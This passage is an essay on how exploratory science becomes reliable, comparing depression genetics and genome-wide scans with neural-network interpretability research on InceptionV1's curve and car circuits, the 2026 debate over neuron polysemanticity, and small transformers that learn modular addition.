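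They published their first paper in 1959 and went on to compare many more cells. For *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962) they recorded from forty cats. The receptive fields of "simple" cells were divided by parallel straight lines into areas where light excited the cell and areas where light inhibited it. From a map of these areas, they could predict which line would work best. A line at right angles to the best one had no effect anywhere in the field, and neither did light spread over the whole field. "Complex" cells responded to a line at their preferred angle wherever it fell in the field. Hubel and Wiesel could explain this by supposing that each complex cell received signals from many simple cells that preferred the same angle in slightly different places.

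Some of Hubel and Wiesel's interpretation held up less well than their basic finding. They described a third class of cells, which preferred short lines to long ones, and named them "hypercomplex" because they thought these cells were the next stage after complex cells. Another researcher later found the same preference in cells that were otherwise simple, and by 1981 Hubel thought "hypercomplex" was a poor name. He also said that the exact connections that make a cell prefer an angle were still unknown, more than twenty years after the accident with the slide.

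Hubel and Wiesel also missed early evidence that the visual cortex is arranged in columns of cells that prefer the same angle. Vernon Mountcastle, who had discovered columns in another part of the cortex, visited while they were recording three neighboring cells that all preferred the same angle. None of the three men realized what this meant, and Hubel and Wiesel only found the columns later.

### Candidate genes for depression

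Researchers looking for the genetic causes of depression started with much more definite ideas. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, so researchers turned to *SLC6A4*, the gene for a protein that takes serotonin back into nerve cells. A gene chosen for its known biological role is called a candidate gene. Researchers then checked whether people with depression carried a particular variant of *SLC6A4* more often than people without depression.

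*The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, found more than 1,500 articles in a search for genetic association and depression. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, often with conflicting results. Meta-analyses had pooled the available studies for 26 of these genes, and seven were significant at the 5% level. That is more than the one or two expected by chance if none of the 26 mattered, but a meta-analysis carries over the faults of the studies it combines, including the bias toward publishing positive results. Of five meta-analyses of the best-known *SLC6A4* variant, three found a significant association and two did not.

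Richard Border and colleagues tested the candidate gene approach in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019). They selected the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with depression. In preregistered analyses of existing samples, which ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people, they checked whether variants of these genes were associated with depression, and whether the variants made people more vulnerable to hardships such as childhood abuse.

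They found no clear evidence of either. As a set, the 18 candidates were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. Border and colleagues showed that measurement error was unlikely to explain the result, even though large samples often rely on crude measures of depression. They concluded that the many associations reported earlier were probably false positives. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), senior author Matthew Keller said that depression is heritable, but through many variants that each have a minuscule effect.

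The candidate-gene researchers had chosen their genes in advance, for biological reasons, but this gave them little protection. They could still choose the variant, the definition of depression, the kind of hardship and the group of people to analyse, which are the kind of choices Gelman and Loken call forking paths.

Small samples also made positive results less reliable. Suppose that 10 out of 200 candidate genes affect depression, and that a typical study has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. If researchers test each gene once at the 5% level, they can expect 2 true findings (10 × 0.2) and 9.5 false ones (190 × 0.05). More than four out of five positive results would be false, even if every researcher was honest and ran only one analysis.

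Biological plausibility helps researchers choose which genes to study only if it makes a gene much more likely than others to matter. For depression it apparently did not, and researchers spent years explaining and extending associations that probably did not exist. Some of this work continues. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, assesses candidate-gene studies and calls many of their results biologically plausible, but considers it statistically unlikely that any single common variant has a large and reliable effect of this kind.

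### How genome-wide scans became reliable

In a genome-wide scan, researchers read a very large number of variants in each person's DNA and, without favoring any gene, test whether the frequency of each variant differs between people with and without depression.

People tend to inherit neighboring variants together, so many of these tests overlap. By the usual estimate, a scan of common variants amounts to about a million independent tests. If none of the variants had any effect, a million tests at the 5% level would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide the 5% by the number of tests:

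0.05 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁸

When there are no real associations to find, a scan using this threshold has only about a 5% chance of producing any false positives. Brain-imaging researchers also have to correct for running many tests. The best-known example of what can happen without this correction is a scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show brain activity.

The strict threshold also makes real effects harder to find. To pass, a variant's estimated effect has to be about 5.45 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.96 at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the required sample grows by a factor of (5.45 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)², or about five. When the effects are tiny, detecting them requires hundreds of thousands of people.

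Early scans fell far short of that. *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression*, a 2015 review, reported that genome-wide scans had been no better than candidate-gene studies at clearly identifying variants. Geneticists responded by pooling their data. One analysis of 461,134 people found 44 regions of the genome associated with depression, and a later one of 807,553 people found 102 variants. The researchers checked those 102 in about 1.3 million other people and found the association again for 87. This check matters because chance usually inflates the strongest results in a scan, and testing them in a new sample removes that inflation.

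The scans also have weaknesses. To include so many people, some used a single question about seeking help for depression, worries or tension to classify people as depressed. Some of the variants they found may therefore have more to do with worrying or going to the doctor than with depression, and a second sample that uses the same question would repeat the mistake. Because neighboring variants are often inherited together, a scan usually identifies a stretch of DNA without showing which gene in it matters, or how.

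Border and colleagues tested hypotheses too, so the failure of the candidate genes doesn't show that exploration is more reliable than hypothesis testing. A few studies as large as theirs could have ruled out the candidates much earlier. The scans became reliable because geneticists counted all their tests, collected enough people and checked the results in new ones. Correcting for the number of tests in the same way across GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would give a significance threshold of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But researchers can easily get more text to run through a language model, and with enough text even a trivial correlation can pass any threshold. In interpretability, the size of an effect therefore deserves more attention than its significance.

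### Instruments that measure thousands of things at once

Franklin explains why biologists turned to this sort of search by comparing two studies of yeast. In the early 1980s, Lynna Hereford's group asked how a dividing cell controls its supply of histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. They suspected that the cell does this by varying its amount of histone mRNA, the working copy of a gene that the cell uses to make a protein. They measured the mRNA with a Northern blot, which handles one kind of mRNA at a time and can take more than a day. In roughly two decades, biologists using such methods identified about 100 genes whose activity varies over the cycle of cell division.

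In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues used DNA microarrays, glass slides with spots that detect the mRNA of every yeast gene at once, to collect about 400,000 measurements. They found about 800 genes whose activity follows the cell cycle. They had no "local theory", Franklin's term for a hypothesis about particular genes, but they did have a "background theory", since they knew a good deal about cell division and had reason to think that gene activity drives it.

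Franklin argues that the efficiency of exploration depends on the instrument. A researcher who can make only one measurement a day benefits from a hypothesis, because a gene picked at random will usually show nothing. Measuring every gene will probably reveal something, including connections that nobody would have spent a day checking. Researchers still need background theory to suggest what kind of thing is worth measuring. Even an instrument that measured many things at once would not have made it a good use of time to blow a trumpet at the tulips every morning, the kind of crazy experiment that the physicist George Darwin reportedly recommended trying now and then.

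Comparing 100 genes with 800 slightly overstates what the microarray achieved. Biologists also understood how the original 100 were regulated, whereas most of the 800 had only passed a statistical test for a repeating pattern. Spellman's group searched the DNA that controls these genes for shared features and proposed the ones it found as an explanation, which then needed testing. The early depression scans were limited in another way, because a wide instrument takes more measurements of each person without adding people to the study. Franklin herself expects that biologists may need theory-directed experiments again once they have mapped a system well enough.

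O'Malley (2008), in *Exploratory experimentation and scientific practice*, doubts that experiments divide neatly into exploratory and theory-driven ones. She draws on metagenomics, the study of DNA from whole communities of microbes collected in the wild. According to The Scientist's *A Genomic View of Oceanic Life*, Edward DeLong and Oded Béjà led a team in California that discovered an unknown light-absorbing protein in ocean bacteria that nobody had suspected of using light. The team had found a gene that resembled those for known light-absorbing proteins, but the resemblance gave them only a hypothesis about its function. They put the gene into a laboratory bacterium and showed that the protein pumped protons across the cell membrane when exposed to light. O'Malley argues that the two kinds of experiment interact in cases like this, and she adds a third category, "natural history experimentation".

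Elliott regards instruments like the microarray as just one way of varying conditions. Brachet varied them by studying the same substances with as many techniques as possible. Elliott also describes exploration that begins when an established theory fails. Toxicologists normally expect harm to increase with the mass of a substance, but for very small particles the surface area seems to matter more. They now vary the particles' size, shape, charge and coating to find out which properties make them harmful. They also scan for changes in gene activity, though the results mean little without earlier knowledge of what the genes do. If genes involved in inflammation become more active, for instance, the particle may be toxic.

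### Should AI researchers work like biologists?

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that AI researchers should study complex networks much as biologists study organisms. Many existing methods for explaining AI answer a narrow question in a particular setting, such as which features of a loan application most influenced a decision. Kästner and Crook think that no collection of such answers will explain how the whole system works.

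They recommend what they call coordinated discovery strategies, which largely match Sharkey and colleagues' cycle of decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. A further check is to rebuild the mechanism from its description and compare the result with the original.

One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP could classify an apple as a phone if a paper label reading "phone" was stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests had not predicted this mistake, and knowing that the label influenced the answer did not explain it. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand. This supports the case for studying a model's internals, though explaining a failure afterward is weaker evidence than predicting it.

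Kästner and Crook answer several objections. To understand a model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, they say researchers need to find recurring patterns, not inspect every parameter. Neuroscientists still do not understand the brain after decades of similar work, but Kästner and Crook argue that AI researchers know every connection in a network and can perform any experiment on it with complete precision. If researchers lack the right concepts, they can invent them, as biologists have. Kästner and Crook are cautiously optimistic, and leave it to further research to show how far particular networks can be broken down into parts.

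They concede that the work takes much time, money and skill, and may be worthwhile only where mistakes would be serious. They also warn that relying too heavily on visualizations invites confirmation bias, because the researcher makes many choices in producing them. To counter this, they propose combining several kinds of evidence and ruling out rival explanations, much as Brachet checked his stains with an enzyme and with chemical measurements.

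That advice is sound but leaves out some of what geneticists learned from studying depression. The candidate-gene studies also belong to the life sciences, and the researchers could cite several kinds of evidence, including the effects of drugs and a plausible biological mechanism. They still needed to count how many things they had tried and to test their findings in a large new sample. Kästner and Crook say little about either, and their main evidence that the approach works on neural networks is a single case, the curve detectors that Chris Olah and colleagues found in the image classifier InceptionV1.

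## The InceptionV1 circuits and their reinterpretation in 2026

InceptionV1 is a network that Google researchers introduced in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied its neurons one by one. They claimed that neural networks contain features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and compared them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong.

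### Seven arguments for curve detectors

The best-supported example in *Zoom In* is a family of early-layer neurons that respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves.

Four of the arguments concern the images that activate the neurons. Feature visualization, a technique that starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a neuron respond more, reliably produced curves. The photographs that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it moderately contained imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. The researchers also made artificial images of curves, varying the angle, the bend and the background. The neurons responded to these as expected, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the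 researchers gradually rotated a photograph, the neuron that had been responding stopped and the one for the next angle started responding.

These checks compensate for one another's weaknesses. A curve in a photograph appears with other things, such as the rest of a wheel, so photographs alone can't show that the neuron is responding to the curve. Artificial images can show a curve by itself, but researchers only draw shapes they already suspect matter. Feature visualization doesn't depend on what researchers suspect, though it may find only one of several things that activate the neuron.

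Two more arguments come from the weights, which neuroscientists can rarely measure. First, each curve detector receives signals from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights are positive for short pieces of curve that lie along the neuron's preferred arc, and negative for pieces in the same places that bend the opposite way. The researchers could therefore read a method of detecting curves directly from the weights. Second, the neurons in later layers that use the curve detectors respond to curved shapes, such as circles and spirals.

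For the last argument, the researchers built a replacement circuit, setting all its weights by hand to follow the method they had read from the network. It behaved much like the original. This comes closest to a hypothesis test, because someone who had misunderstood the neurons would probably have built a circuit that behaved differently. Olah and colleagues still allowed that the neurons might respond rarely or weakly to other things.

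### The car feature and the dog neurons

A later layer of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that responds to cars. It combines signals from neurons that detect windows, which should be near the top of a car, and wheels, near the bottom. Olah and colleagues were surprised to find that the next layer had no comparable car detector, and that the car neuron was instead connected to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

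"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" concluded that, to save space, InceptionV1 was storing its car feature in neurons that detected dogs, and called this superposition. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so a later layer could still distinguish them. Another neuron also seemed to combine unrelated things, responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

There was much less evidence for this reading than for curve detectors. It consisted of the weights in one part of the network and the images that led the researchers to label the receiving neurons as dog detectors. They did not show that a later neuron recovered the car feature, and they did not build a replacement circuit.

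If networks do store features this way, studying neurons one at a time is a poor way to understand a network, and researchers first need to separate the features. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 article in Anthropic's interpretability series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, developed this idea and used very small networks trained on artificial data to show that superposition can occur. The article reported no known earlier work that had unambiguously demonstrated superposition in a neural network, so by its own account the car circuit had not done so. The blog post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* nevertheless used the car circuit to illustrate why neurons are hard to interpret.

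Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a popular way to separate features. Researchers adopted them partly because of a doubtful example, but they still proved useful when eventually applied to InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the original family. It also reports that SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

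### Olah and Jermyn's defense of qualitative research

Much of the evidence in *Zoom In* consists of images and patterns that readers have to judge by eye. Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024) that a young field needs this kind of evidence.

Olah and Jermyn write that researchers in a mature field can often test one hypothesis against another. Physicists can use a gravitational-wave experiment to compare general relativity with a specific rival because they have good reason to think that the truth lies among a few known theories, and one number may be enough to choose between them. Interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider, and still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. Olah and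 Jermyn conclude that the field must first find out which hypotheses are worth considering, and that single numbers carry too little information to guide that search.

They also warn that a precise number can measure the wrong thing. Anscombe's quartet consists of four small datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different on a graph. They complain that in some interpretability papers, researchers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to an interesting property, and measure it very rigorously without establishing that it tracks the property.

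Olah and Jermyn's example comes from their own team's work on SAEs. Researchers usually train an SAE with a penalty that keeps most of its features inactive on any given input. The team tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off as a feature's activation grows. The new penalty looked very promising on summary statistics. The team realized that these statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features themselves.

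According to Olah and Jermyn, summary statistics are appealing partly because they fit into familiar graphs, whereas thousands of features require custom interactive displays. Familiar graphs are also easier to defend to other scientists. Olah and Jermyn accept quantitative research, but they expect useful metrics to come from qualitative work and think researchers should be sceptical of new ones.

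Olah and Jermyn propose judging whether a qualitative result is real by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so complex and detailed that it cannot be noise or a measurement artifact. Such a pattern must reflect something about the object, even if nobody understands what. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, a flaw in the lens could have distorted the picture but could not have produced all those cells. The finding would hold even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of other things and reported none of them. Olah and Jermyn think the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors are just as clearly more than noise.

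The argument fails when the structure could have come from somewhere else. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's answer. They can look highly organized, but with some methods most of that organization comes from the original image, so the map reveals little about the network. Olah and Jermyn say that researchers then need another argument or an experiment.

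Their defense is better at showing that a pattern exists than at showing what it means. They accept that people could argue about how to interpret the curve detectors' weights, and warn that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research. The car neuron's connections were real too, but someone looking at them could not tell whether the network was storing a car feature in neurons that mainly detect dogs or doing something more ordinary.

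### Cammarata's new reading

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, rejected the superposition interpretation he had helped publish. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents his alternative as an informal working hypothesis. He writes that he and Olah found the car circuit in 2019, that it was the only such example he ever saw, and that he knows of no other in print. He argues that if the network had stored the car feature among the dog neurons, later neurons should have recovered it from that combination, and he says that none do.

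*推翻一切！* (Leiphone 雷峰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes how he reached this view. His team used AI agents to trace signals through the circuit and disable parts of it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object, such as a dog or a car, is symmetrical and faces the camera. The signal then goes to circuits that classify cars and circuits that classify dogs. Feature visualization had produced images of dogs because the training set contained many more dogs than cars.

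The team also reexamined the neuron that responds to cats and cars. They adjusted feature visualization to match more closely how real photographs activate the network, and looked at what pushes the neuron in both the positive and negative directions. It responded positively to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a flame and the front of a car, and negatively to round things.

Cammarata accepts that the late layers of InceptionV1 are messy, but blames problems in the network's design, made worse by weak interpretability tools. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he added architectural improvements that are now common, without changing the model's size or training data, he found that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and says all of them are broadly understandable.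 A smaller network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific kinds.

He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding to inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

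Leiphone also describes an experiment in which Cammarata reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All 10 neurons were interpretable, and a single neuron for curves and rings had replaced 10 separate curve detectors. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated features, the 10 neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features.

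This result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always leads to superposition. But superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and a single photograph usually contains many curves. The smaller versions of the redesigned network are a better test, since they also had to handle rare things, such as particular kinds of car.

### How thresholds affect the figures

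Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one direction of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Counting poles instead of neurons affects the result, because a neuron with one job in each direction counts as two poles with one job each rather than one neuron with two jobs.

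The figure also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. Another responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Each neuron has one function if researchers count only strong activations, but several related functions if they include weaker ones. Researchers must also decide what to count as one thing, such as whether to group similar idioms from two languages. When Cammarata looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, he estimated that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He warns readers not to treat any of these numbers as precise, and says he included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one.

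A less obvious problem is that selective rechecking can bias the total. When the team's tool reported that a neuron had unrelated jobs, the researchers investigated and almost always found a connection. For example, some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred when the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it only used the preceding text. These corrections may all be right, but the total can still be wrong if the researchers don't check the favorable results equally closely. Suppose a tool classifies 900 out of 1,000 poles as having one job and 100 as mixed, and is wrong about a tenth of each group. The correct number with one job is 820 (810 + 10), but a researcher who rechecks only the 100 mixed ones will report 910 (900 + 10).

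The 90% is also not directly comparable with older results. Cammarata contrasts it with a 2023 OpenAI project he started, which found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. OpenAI scored descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, so a description could get the neuron's main function right and still score low.

In November, Goodfire published a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), that tested some of these ideas more directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each piece of text to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. For each input, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This is a reason to concentrate on strong activations even if they are no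 easier to interpret. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a large effect on something the model rarely does.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which parts of the model activate each neuron and which parts use its output. They grouped similar cases and called each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode or one dominant mode, but some were genuinely polysemantic. The study includes baselines with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. If a method finds equally simple modes in such mixtures, finding them in neurons is not evidence that neurons are special.

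These random-direction baselines still use a trained model, so they cannot replace a random-network control. Such a control is needed because *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found similar interpretability scores for SAE features whether or not the underlying model had been trained.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used these descriptions to judge whether a neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This is a fairly easy test. The description "days of the week" could pass it even if the neuron responds to Wednesday but not Thursday, because random text rarely contains either word.

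Two of the other tests were harder. In one, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, and checked how much of the damage they could undo with activations simulated from the neuron's description. For strong activations, the simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. In the other test, the descriptions helped a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and pieces of words).

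### Critics and related studies

Many people welcomed the essay. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI may also have had a business interest in the work, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the company had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

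Other researchers were less impressed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

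Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said his findings were not a full solution and that it remained unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. This partly answers Hilton, whose figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can understand most of a model's neurons individually without understanding how the model works as a whole. The companion study weakens Potts's objection by reporting measurements, but these concern individual neurons more than the behaviour of whole models.

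inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the companion study's sparsity figures all come from one model. This group of researchers tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep active for every token if its loss was to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons has a clear description, nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one prediction.

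inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out part of the model. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or about 7.8%, but left untouched another expert that is always active. If that expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. By ranking all the neurons together, inneratom-ai could reduce this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

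A neuron can look very selective if its expert only receives certain kinds of text. In two other models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the model's own system for choosing experts. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent simplicity came from how the tokens were grouped. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

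In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic obtained results more favorable to neurons. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and the neuron contributes "John" to both answers, which connects two topics that otherwise look unrelated. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

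This measure is useful, but it allows a neuron to contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated concept on another. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

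Even if neurons are clear, superposition could still occur elsewhere in a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater. Linsefors does not expect it in the neurons, partly because overlapping features would interfere with each other too much. If this is right, Cammarata may be correct about neurons, but researchers still need a way to separate features in the residual stream.

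The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers hoped interpretability would help them anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. But a description that works on ordinary text may not hold in the unusual cases where a model misbehaves.

### Observation and interpretation in the car circuit

If Cammarata is right, Olah and colleagues correctly identified in 2020 which neurons the car neuron was connected to, but misinterpreted the connection. The error began when they called those neurons dog detectors. That label was already a hypothesis, although it looked like part of the observation, and it relied on images in which dogs were likely to dominate. They then added a second hypothesis, that the network was storing the car in those neurons for later use.

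They could have tested the label with images of symmetrical, forward-facing objects other than dogs, and the storage hypothesis by examining the weights leading to later layers. They had already used these methods on the curve detectors. More exploration, such as a search for similar circuits, might also have revealed how unusual this one was.

Cammarata's reading could go wrong in a similar way. "V shape" is also a label that researchers chose after looking at images, and recursive generalization allows many connections. Leiphone describes an example from the essay in which a neuron begins with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things and to round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and ends with broccoli. If each step only has to be related to an earlier one, a determined researcher can connect almost anything. Szollosi and Donkin's complaint about theories flexible enough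 to explain any result applies here.

Cammarata has evidence beyond the labels. He has followed neurons as they develop during training, which can show whether the intermediate steps occurred, and his team disabled parts of the car circuit. Neither shows how often people would find a connection between unrelated inputs.

Researchers could measure that with a blind test. Judges would see some sets of inputs that activate a single neuron pole and others that combine inputs from two unrelated poles, without being told which is which. If the judges also found one main job in most of the combined sets, the 90% figure would mean little. inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study of Cammarata's 90% claim, which would be a natural place for this comparison.

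## Small networks that learn arithmetic

It is hard to settle what InceptionV1's neurons do because nobody can state exactly what a network must compute to recognize a car. With arithmetic, researchers can define the task exactly and run the network on every possible input. Since 2023 several groups have studied very similar small networks this way and have still disagreed about how the networks work.

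The simplest task is addition modulo p, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by p. A clock does this with p = 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock it shows 2 o'clock.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible input pairs. The network soon answered those correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

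Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, noticed that values inside the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. The team then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were prominent where the network first represents its inputs, and later parts of the network mainly used five of those six.

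Sines and cosines describe waves, but they also describe positions on a circle. The team inferred that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. It can do this with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a clock, 9 has the angle x = 270° and 5 has the angle y = 150°. The cosine of x + y is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock.

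The network then scores every possible answer. For an answer at angle z, the score is cos(x + y − z), the cosine of the gap between the total and that answer. A cosine is highest when the angle is zero, so 2 o'clock gets the top score of 1. 1 and 3 o'clock get 0.87, and 8 o'clock, on the opposite side, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbors would score 0.998, barely below the correct answer's 1. The network therefore adds scores from several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Suppose the clock had a second circle on which each hour moved the hand by 150° instead of 30°. The neighbors 1 and 3 would score −0.87 on this second circle, cancelling their 0.87 on the first. The correct answer would have a total score of 2 and the next-highest answer a total score of 1, so the lead would grow from 0.13 to 1.

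Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output clearly raised the network's loss, and removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

They then used the key frequencies to re-examine training. Restricted loss measures the network's error when only those frequencies are kept in its output, and excluded loss measures the error when they are removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network improved on its training pairs even without the key frequencies, so it was memorizing. Over the next 8,000, it came to depend on them, although it still did badly on new pairs. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorized answers. The algorithm had therefore formed gradually before the sudden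 improvement known as grokking.

Barez and colleagues consider grokking the setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely. They also point out that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism, so the measures could not have predicted this jump. A later theory explains grokking as competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. It predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed. In one of them, ungrokking, a network goes back to memorizing.

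The identities require multiplication, but a neuron in this network only adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. Nanda and colleagues found the right products in the output of the layer of neurons but did not explain how the layer produces them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out this gap and argues that the neurons together carry out numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces.

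### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether similar networks always find the same algorithm. They named the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described the Clock, and trained networks on addition modulo 59. The Clock needs attention for multiplication, so in some networks they fixed attention so that it could only add the two inputs' representations.

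These networks often placed the numbers on circles too, but they used the midpoint between the two inputs. On a clock face, 1 + 1, 12 + 2 and 9 + 5 all make 2. The midpoints of these pairs all lie on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock, though at different distances from the center. Every answer has its own line, so the network can identify the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the Pizza because the lines cut the circle into slices. It needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and two neurons can compute an absolute value if one handles positive inputs and the other handles negative inputs.

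The Pizza fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, though the first pair makes 2 and the second makes 8. More generally, the score shrinks as the inputs move apart:

Clock score = cos(x + y − z)

Pizza score = |cos((x − y)/2)| × cos(x + y − z)

For 9 and 5, the extra factor is |cos 60°|, which halves the score. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their main Pizza network, it answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

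"The Clock and the Pizza" proposed two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. The first, distance irrelevance, takes pairs of inputs that are equally far apart and measures how much the correct answer's score varies among them, as a share of its overall variation. It was 0.17 for the Pizza network, whose scores depend heavily on distance, and 0.85 for a Clock network. The second, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' representations. It was 99.37% for the Pizza network, where the responses are nearly the same, and 33.36% for the Clock network.

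Zhong and colleagues also fitted both formulas to the Pizza network's output, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a researcher who knew only the Clock might have dismissed the remaining quarter as noise.

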